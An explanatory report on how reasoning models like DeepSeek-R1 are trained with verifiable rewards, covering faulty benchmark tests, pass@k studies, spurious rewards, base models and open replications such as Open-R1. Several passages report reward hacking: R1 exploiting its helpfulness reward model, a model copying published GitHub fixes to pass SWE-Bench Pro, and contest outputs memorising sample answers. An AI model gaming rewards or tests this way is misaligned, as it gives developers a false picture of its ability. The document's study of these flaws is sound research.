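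A perfect answer checker would still reward lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options will be right in about 4 of 16 attempts, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before those guesses. This matters for R1's 22,000 science questions, which had between four and eight options. As a precaution, *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes discarding any question that a small model gets right in one of eight tries without reasoning first. This reduces guessing but doesn't detect bad reasoning on the questions that remain.

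### Errors in testing code

Tests for code can pass bad programs and reject good ones. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CodeContests, a widely used set of contest problems whose test cases were largely made by randomly changing existing tests. Only 67.1 per cent of its 1.18 million generated tests obeyed the rules of their problems. A problem might specify a network without loops, for instance, but have a test that contains a loop. For more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct human submissions.

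One language model wrote test generators, and another wrote programs that check whether the tests are valid. Evaluating the new tests on 1.72 million human submissions took more than 300 million program runs. The number of problems with accurate tests almost doubled. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the problems with the most accurate tests did slightly better on LiveCodeBench than one trained on the original set, scoring 81.2 per cent rather than 78.6 on medium problems and 34.0 per cent rather than 32.9 on hard ones.

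Real software is harder to check than contest programs because a bug report, unlike a contest problem, usually doesn't state exactly what the output should be. Developers of training tasks typically pair a bug report from GitHub with the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public set of such tasks. They had models from Anthropic and OpenAI look for faulty tests, and confirmed each suspected fault by running an alternative fix.

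Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55 per cent had a test that rejected correct fixes. The true share may be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers examined 45 suspicious test conditions without seeing the models' verdicts, they agreed that only 33 required something the task hadn't specified. In a sample of fixes that passed the tests, at least 26 per cent were wrong.

In one task, the model had to add a warning whose wording wasn't given in the bug report, but the hidden test required the original programmers' exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. The model had probably seen the sentence in pretraining, so the test rewarded remembering it rather than programming skill.

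These errors affect what a model learns. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than one trained on the original tasks. On the second benchmark, training on the original tasks brought no improvement. The usual shortcut, dropping tasks the model never solves, did not help on average because those tasks contribute almost nothing to learning. The harmful tasks are those that some attempts pass for the wrong reason.

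Benchmarks built the same way have similar flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks from an older benchmark. OpenAI had picked those tasks because models solved them inconsistently, so the share across all 500 tasks in the benchmark is probably lower.

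Stricter tests are only a partial solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes a project whose added tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed before. The project first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of 500 tasks because they required details of the original programmers' solution. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's fixes passed the official tests for 85.0 per cent of tasks. For only 58.2 per cent of tasks, a search found no input on which the fix behaved differently from the original solution. Some of those differences may be harmless, so the second figure probably understates how many fixes were correct.

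A model can also pass the tests without solving the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a leading model copied published solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Hidden tests work better against cheating in contest programming. *X-Coder* (2026) found a cheating pattern in 60 of 700 outputs, mostly memorised answers to the sample cases, and 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test.

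### R1's helpfulness reward

No program can check whether a reply is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a reward model, a neural network that scores replies. It trained this model on 66,000 pairs of replies that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. DeepSeek had each pair judged four times and kept only those with a clear winner. It also made sure that preferred and rejected replies had similar lengths, so that the reward model would not favour replies for being long.

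R1 still learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. A chart in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces falls. The problem was visible because Codeforces was an independent check. DeepSeek would have had more trouble noticing if the model's writing had got worse in the same way.

DeepSeek found that longer training with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 steps. R1's Codeforces rating still rose over the final stage as a whole, so 400 steps were evidently few enough to avoid serious damage.

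The effect of those steps on the quality of R1's replies is harder to judge. R1's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model compares replies, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 per cent in the final stage. But DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the preference pairs for its reward model, so some of the gain may come from training R1 to score well with a similar judge.

For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek relied mainly on examples prepared by people and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Software engineering tasks had a usable check, but it was slow to run. R1 improved on the chat model DeepSeek-V3 much more where DeepSeek could check answers quickly. Its Codeforces rating was 2,029, against 1,134 for V3, while on SWE-bench Verified it solved 49.2 per cent of tasks, against 42.0 per cent for V3.

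### Beyond mathematics and contest programming

Researchers have since tried to replace the missing checks with rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for a good answer. A model judges the answer against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, whether the answer is correct. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. Reward hacking remains possible because a model still does the judging, but narrow criteria should leave less room for it than one overall score.

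Model judges can also choose among finished answers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge picked one of three fixes, each from a different model, and its picks solved 78.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The best single model solved 76.8 per cent, and a perfect judge would have reached 84.4. The judge achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement, so it would be a weak substitute for tests as a source of reward.

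Formal proof checkers come closest to the rules of Go. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows from stated rules, so they can reward the proofs that DeepSeek had to exclude. Nvidia's model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) was trained on formal proofs as one of 21 kinds of task. *SWE-Proof* applies proof checking to software. Its system built machine-checked reference solutions for 242 of 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The remaining difficulty is stating the right requirement, since a correct proof of the wrong one is useless.

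Most commercial effort now goes into environments, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, where a model carries out tasks and a grader scores the result. Some developers publish theirs, and Nvidia has released most of those it used for Nemotron 3 Super. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) comes with environments, training software and a small starting model, and reports that training with them produced substantial gains in several domains. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) includes an open reinforcement learning set, which helped an 8-billion-parameter model score higher on average across seven benchmarks than earlier models of its size.

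Language models are also making environments easier to build. In *CodeMidas* (2026), agents read existing open-source programs, described what parts of them should do and wrote tests by running the original code. They produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages, and performance improved as the number of good tasks increased. The original code's behavior determines which answers are correct, much as the rules of Go determine who won, but any bugs in that code are also treated as correct.

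### Prices, secrecy and what is easy to copy

The largest buyers keep most of their environments private. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000 and, in rare cases, $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

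SemiAnalysis reports that copies of websites for training models to use a browser cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000.

R1's table lists 80,000 checkable questions. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that many tasks would cost $16 million to $160 million. DeepSeek avoided this expense because exams, competitions and the web already contained most of what it needed. Smaller sets are affordable. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used 1,700 expert-written tasks from the data company Surge AI. At the same rates, those tasks would cost $340,000 to $3.4 million.

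Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than maintaining quality as the number of tasks grew. They worried most about reward hacking, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. A follower with money but no experience would therefore probably still lose time.

A verifier makes a capability easy to copy when the problems are public and the check is fast and nearly exact. Mathematics with short answers and contest programming meet those conditions, and R1 caught up with o1 in exactly those subjects. Formal proof is likely to be easy to copy too, since anyone can run a proof checker. The raw material for real software tasks is public, but many of the tests are faulty, so a lab trying to catch up needs to do more auditing. The 2026 audits suggest that language models can do much of the auditing.

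In office work, the environment is the main barrier. The companies that own the software know its unusual cases best, and a laboratory can buy exclusive rights to a set of tasks. Even a developer that releases its model may withhold the environment. DeepSeek published the weights of its later model V4 with a paper of more than 50 pages, but *OpenThoughts-Agent* notes that only two paragraphs describe the training data. Anyone repeating its training would have to build their own tasks and graders. DeepMind could not have withheld the rules of Go, because they were already public.

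## What the pretrained base model contributes

AlphaZero began with random parameters, whereas R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. V3-Base is a "mixture of experts" network, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training text included a great deal of mathematics and code. This let the model write plausible solutions from the start, and reinforcement learning could strengthen the good ones.

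Go programs can learn without pretraining because even a game of random moves has a winner to learn from. A language model with random parameters would write strings of unrelated tokens, and the verifier would almost never find a correct answer among them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names this as a key difference from AlphaGo Zero.

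DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6 per cent of AIME 2024 before any reinforcement learning. If a model has a 15.6 per cent chance of answering a particular question correctly, a group of 16 answers will include at least one correct answer 93 per cent of the time, which gives GRPO a success to reinforce. If the chance is 1 per cent, that figure drops to 15 per cent, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the figure is under 2 per cent. A weak base model therefore gets no training signal from most of its groups of answers.

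### Size and subject matter

In DeepSeek's early runs, reinforcement learning without worked examples failed on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters but succeeded on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion, so model size seems to determine whether the method works. DeepSeek advises other researchers to use large models when they test it.

But size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B improved and was no larger than the 7-billion-parameter model that failed. Qwen had given it extra pretraining on mathematics. A small model with that pretraining may produce enough correct solutions to learn from the rewards, while a general model of the same size may not. DeepSeek doesn't identify the 7-billion-parameter model that failed or say how long it was trained, so longer training of Qwen2-Math-7B could also explain part of the difference.

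In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of the same size, about 3 billion parameters. The models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, learned to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, the player could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and trained for 250 steps. Qwen ended at about 60 per cent and Llama at 30.

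The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backing out of a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before training began, while Llama showed little of any. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed them more often than the small Llama, but less often than the small Qwen.

They then gave Llama the missing habits by training it briefly on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had written to display them. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen's results from the same reinforcement learning. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked equally well, while filler text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent. Llama therefore needed examples of how to search for an answer, rather than correct answers or just practice at writing more.

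A stronger model wrote those examples, so the experiment includes a small amount of distillation. In a further test that used no Countdown solutions, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages they had selected for the four habits, and Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. This is good evidence that the content of pretraining matters independently of size, although it comes from one puzzle and two small models. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that base models can already perform individual complex reasoning actions after pretraining.

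### One attempt or 256

If the base model already has these habits, reinforcement learning might only make it use them more reliably. Researchers have tried to test this by comparing pass@1 with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, the model solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B.

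| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model's success rate on a single attempt is four times the base model's. But given 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one, because training made it reliable on that problem and unable to solve the other.

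In practice, researchers sample *n* answers to a question, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct answer. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues applied this measure to models that several groups had trained with verifiable rewards, sampling up to 1,024 answers per question. The base models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts.

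The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, practised problems | pass@256, practised problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
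| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the practised problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by three points. Some of that fall may come from the small problem set. With 128 problems per step, the model went through the set about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its set 1.6 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the practised problems and by only 3 points on new ones, which suggests the model was increasingly memorising. Repetition can't be the full explanation, though, because the same pattern appeared in models other groups trained on other data.

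On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Guessing is a serious concern with so many attempts, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program that picked them at random would hit a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18, and read the successful solutions to the hardest of these. The base model had solved seven of these hardest problems. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution.

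Programming is a better test because a guess almost never passes a full set of test cases. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 after, losing four and gaining one. The one it gained is the only sign of new ability in these lists, and it could be chance.

The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. The base model gave them high probabilities, similar to those of its own more typical answers. The researchers used only two problems, so this result adds little to the counts above.

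Six reinforcement learning algorithms produced similar results. Their pass@1 on the new problems ranged from 23.8 to 28.1 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for the base model's pass@256. A follower therefore loses little by not knowing which algorithm the leader used. The choice of base model makes a much larger difference, as the Countdown experiment shows.

A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, while R1 scored 79.8 per cent with a single answer. So even if reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, it gives users a capability they didn't have before. But if most of that capability was already in the base model, any competitor with a similar base model can bring it out too.

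### Rewards that carry no information

The most surprising evidence for this view comes from rewards unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and five rewards. The model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
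| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. But Llama 3.1 and Ai2's open model OLMo 2 hardly improved with the flawed rewards and sometimes got worse, so the effect depended on the base model.

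Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 per cent when they didn't. During training with flawed rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. Training apparently made the model use a useful method more often, without any information about which answers were right.

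Researchers disagree about how a coin toss can do this. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's clipping. With a clipping range of 0.2, once a word's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20 per cent, only pushes back towards its starting value still count. A word that starts at 85 per cent can fall past the lower limit but can't reach the upper one, which would be 102 per cent. Over many random pushes, such a word becomes likelier on balance, and so do the model's most common habits. DeepSeek used a much wider range in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so this effect was probably weak there.

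Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a test Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen's training data ended, also support this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

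*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That reply covers the training questions, but the reconstruction experiment is about the test questions. Some of the gain may also come from the model just getting used to the chat format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowers the base model's score, which makes the starting point artificially low.

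*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, autumn 2026) uses newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid memorised tests. It studies OLMo 2, for which Ai2 has published copies saved at many points during pretraining. Random rewards still produced gains, so memorisation can't be the only cause. The gains appeared only in copies from late in pretraining, after Ai2 had switched from general web text to a selected mixture with more high-quality and task-focused material, a phase developers call mid-training.

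In one experiment, Mao and colleagues compared the last copy of the model before mid-training with one from just after mid-training began, which had read 5 billion more tokens, or about 0.13 per cent more text. Both copies trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. When the answers came from the later copy, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When they came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Since everything else was identical, the difference between the two copies' gains must come from the models that were learning.

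The averages are a fairer measure than the best individual runs, which show larger gains, with one rising from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. Picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the selection adds information that the random rewards lacked.

In the study, two copies of OLMo 2 each scored 3.5 per cent on the arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other reached 55 per cent. A developer trying to copy a reasoning model therefore can't choose a base model by its test score alone, and may have to run a trial to find out how well a model will learn.

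These results also weaken some evidence about training methods, because an improvement on Qwen may come more from the model than from the method. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen had become the default choice for open research on verifiable rewards. They tested two published methods that had worked on Qwen and found that these often brought no improvement on other model families.

### When training adds new ability

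Yue and colleagues used runs that were short by industrial standards, and left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond the abilities it started with. Nvidia tried longer training in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes eight consecutive runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Nvidia trained the model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. When progress stalled or scores fell, Nvidia replaced the reference model in GRPO's penalty with the current model and restarted the optimiser, after which the model could improve further. Training took about three weeks on 32 GPUs.

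Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The model had previously trained on R1's solutions, which were rich in mathematics and code, so it probably had the most left to learn about puzzles. Because these scores measure single attempts, they show that long training keeps helping, but not whether the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't solve even with many attempts.

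To settle that, researchers need to know exactly what a model learned in pretraining, and with commercial models they don't. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, therefore pretrained their own models from scratch. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue of the pass@k study.) The models had only 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic stories, such as counting the animals in several zoos. The researchers set the difficulty by the number of operations needed to reach the answer. They checked every step, so a lucky guess didn't count as a solution.

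The researchers pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO with problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the model had practised on. This matches Yue and colleagues' result. But when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond its pretraining, its pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42 points. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too difficult for practice to have this effect. The model could learn to combine familiar steps into longer chains, as long as it sometimes succeeded on its own.

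In another experiment, reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a new setting, for example from zoos to schools, only if the base model had already seen a little of the new setting. The models learned long problems in the first setting, and the researchers varied how many simple two-operation problems the models saw from the second. When these simple problems made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to do this. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

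The researchers also split a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. A developer with limited computing may therefore do better to use some of it to improve the base model first.

The experiment offers a convincing explanation of why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested models on school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, so further training had little left to add. Studies that found new abilities mostly used unfamiliar artificial tasks. But the experiment used tiny models doing arithmetic, so it can't show where the same limits lie for a model thousands of times larger.

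Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar limit in ordinary models. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, plain reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 by 0.5 points. The researchers attribute this to the problems a model never solves, which produce no differences in reward for GRPO to learn from.

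They then found the problems at the edge of each model's ability by sampling 256 answers to every question. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, ten that the model being trained rarely solved and ten that it never solved. The model trained briefly to imitate these solutions, then continued with reinforcement learning, and the researchers repeated this cycle three times. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base model's. A few examples were enough to extend what the models could solve, but those examples came from a stronger model, so the new ability didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what models could solve.

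By late 2026, the dispute has narrowed. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on familiar material, and it can teach new combinations of known steps if the problems are only slightly too hard. It can't do much with problems the model never solves. It is uncertain how far this describes R1. Its pass@64 on AIME 2024 is 90.0 per cent, but we would need the same measurement for DeepSeek-V3-Base to know whether training raised that ceiling.

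AlphaZero had no comparable limit, because self-play kept giving it positions slightly beyond its current skill. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that training needs this level of difficulty to produce new ability.

### The open base models of late 2024

A company that wanted to follow o1 first needed a strong base model. It could pretrain one, which costs far more than the reinforcement learning, or download one of several available by the end of 2024.

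| Base model | Developer | Release in 2024 | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Meta | July and September | 30% on Countdown (3 billion parameters) |
| Qwen2-Math | Alibaba | August | 22.3% on AIME 2024 (7 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September | 60% on Countdown (3 billion), 47.0% on AIME 2024 (32 billion) |
| OLMo 2 | Ai2 | November | clear gains on MATH-500 with correct rewards only (7 billion) |
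| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek | December | 77.9% on AIME 2024, as R1-Zero (671 billion) |

Qwen2.5 did the most to let more groups train reasoning models. Alibaba released it in the same month as o1-preview, in sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version slightly beat o1-preview on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone. So within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, anyone could download a base model that could be trained to match o1-preview on that test, but they still lacked the method and the computing power to apply it.

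The same model fell far short of o1-preview on science questions, probably because a smaller model stores less knowledge from pretraining. An open base model of moderate size therefore made it possible to reproduce o1-preview's mathematical ability but not its full range of abilities.

To match the full o1, a follower needed something closer to DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek had built that model itself, so it could start training R1 without waiting for another company's release. Outsiders could download the model from late December, less than a month before R1 appeared, but few had the hardware to run reinforcement learning on 671 billion parameters, so the smaller Qwen models remained the practical choice for most of them. Even DeepSeek benefited from another company's release, because it used Qwen models for its own small-scale tests.

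Groups with a less suitable base model could still improve it. Llama caught up on Countdown after more pretraining on selected mathematical text, and brief mid-training transformed how OLMo 2 responded to rewards. Both improvements started from a model that someone else had already pretrained at great expense. A group without a base model could not have used DeepSeek's method, even if it knew every detail.

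Most groups that wanted to build a reasoning model depended on a few companies and institutes that gave their base models away, whereas the Go projects needed only a paper and enough computing power. Those companies and institutes had decided to release their models before R1, mostly for other reasons, but their decisions determined who could use R1's method when DeepSeek published it.

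## Open replications after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six small distilled models, but did not release the training data, the training code or the three intermediate models, Dev1 to Dev3. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a reasoning test for AI, calls R1 only "nearly" open source because outsiders could not regenerate its weights.

Hugging Face started Open-R1 eight days after the release to fill these gaps. In the announcement, *Open-R1* (2025), the team asked how DeepSeek had collected its reasoning data, which training settings suited models of different sizes, and how much computing power and data a reasoning model needs. When a reader asked whether anyone had requested the missing material from DeepSeek, one of the post's writers replied that the company had never released training code or datasets for its language models, so the project would have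 to rely on best guesses.

The project's three steps were to copy the distilled models, then R1-Zero, and finally the whole multi-stage process.

### Open-R1's first step

For the first step, Hugging Face needed a large collection of solutions written by R1. Its progress report of 10 February, *Open R1* (2025), describes how the team had R1 solve 400,000 mathematics problems twice each on 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each GPU produced 15 solutions an hour at first and 25 after a change of software. At those rates, 800,000 solutions take between 32,000 and 53,000 GPU-hours. Hugging Face used its own machines, but renting GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour would have cost roughly $64,000 to $107,000.

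An answer checker found at least one correct solution for 55 per cent of the problems. Some of the others failed because their answers in the problem collection were missing or uncheckable. A language model used as a second judge recovered another 28,000 problems. The resulting dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, has about 220,000 problems with checked solutions. It was released three weeks after R1.

More data did not always help. A model trained on the best 94,000 problems did better than one trained on those plus another 131,000, probably because many of the extra problems were easier school exercises. Hugging Face also tried using a reward model to pick the best of several correct solutions, but this worked no better than picking one at random.

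The team announced that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, but the evidence was thin. On AIME 2024, the new model solved 11 of the 30 questions (36.7 per cent) and DeepSeek's solved 13 (43.3 per cent). On the first half of AIME 2025, both solved 6 of 15.

DeepSeek reported 55.5 per cent on AIME 2024 for the same distilled model. Hugging Face later measured 50.8 per cent in one comparison and 51.3 in another, sampling 64 answers per question. DeepSeek did not state how many answers it sampled for each test, so part of the difference may be chance. A gap of a few points between two replications on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

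Hugging Face declared the first step of its Open R1 project complete on 26 May 2025, 126 days after R1's release. It published 350,000 checked solutions by R1 to problems in mathematics, programming and science, along with a model trained on them, OpenR1-Distill-7B. The project's GitHub page, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), compares that model with DeepSeek's.

| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
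|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4% | 37.4% |

The copy performs as well as the original except on MATH-500, where it scores lower. Anyone can repeat the replication because the data, code and settings are public. But both models were trained on R1's solutions, so the result confirms that those solutions are good training data and doesn't show how to train R1 itself.

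In March the team had also published 100,000 of R1's solutions to programming contest problems. It reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on them beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A model trained on another model's solutions can evidently outperform that model in a narrow subject if its training concentrates on that subject.

### The steps that Open-R1 did not finish

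Open-R1 never reported completing its second or third step. In May 2026 the project page was still online but had no news after 26 May 2025. The page for Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025) lists the project's models and datasets. The list includes a collection named after step 1 and another called "Open R1-Zero Math", but nothing that marks step 2 as done. In spring 2026 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the code as unchanged for seven months.

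The team did work on the second step. In early February Lewis Tunstall, one of its researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the project was "going quite fast". Two months later he was keeping a public logbook, *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, under the user name lewtun (2025). His target was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning alone, which scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024. He began with a 7-billion-parameter model to find settings that worked.

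On 1 April he reported a serious bug in the reward. The program that read the stored answers failed on plain numbers such as "6", and whenever it failed, the model got full marks whatever it wrote.

With the bug fixed, training was unstable. Halfway through a run, the model's answers would suddenly become extremely long. Replacing the reference model every 100 steps helped, and removing the penalty for moving away from it helped more, which surprised Tunstall. Reusing each set of answers for four updates instead of one made training about 1.5 times faster but led the model to write gibberish on some questions. Training also became unstable if the reward for following the format counted as much as the reward for correctness.

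By 11 April the rewards were rising steadily, while scores on AIME and MATH-500 rose and then fell. Tunstall suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. Removing the easier problems reduced the decline. With a different problem set, published by another project in March, rewards and test scores improved together. The logbook ends there, without a finished model.

These problems would have been familiar to the Go programmers, who also had to work out settings missing from DeepMind's papers. But each failed attempt costs more with a language model, and failure can be harder to notice because the model can get worse while its reward rises. In Go, programmers can check whether a new network has improved by having it play the old one.

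### Reinforcement learning from open base models

Other groups finished what Open-R1 had attempted, at least for models of moderate size. The cheapest demonstration, TinyZero, came from the University of California, Berkeley, within days of R1. Its developers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the number puzzle Countdown and put the cost at under $30. That figure covers one run on one puzzle and excludes the cost of pretraining Qwen. The trained model is of no use as a general reasoner.

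SimpleRL, a project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used real mathematics problems. HKUST-NLP's *SimpleRL* (2025) lists two models from February, both built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That base model also improves with random rewards, so its gains are weak evidence that the method works on other base models. The group later tested ten base models from several families in a follow-up, SimpleRL-Zoo.

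The Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University ran the first large open experiment and released it on 18 February 2025, 29 days after R1. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models without any worked solutions. They used the older algorithm PPO instead of GRPO and set it to count the final reward in full for every word of an answer, however early. They also dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

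*Open Reasoner Zero*'s 32-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO, scored 48.1 per cent on AIME 2024, slightly above DeepSeek's 47.0 from the same base model. This supports DeepSeek's own tests, which had suggested that a well-tuned PPO could nearly match GRPO. GRPO was therefore not essential to the recipe. *Open Reasoner Zero* reports that the run needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. That doesn't mean it used a tenth of the computing, because the number of answers processed in each step can vary widely. The team released its code, settings, data and weights.

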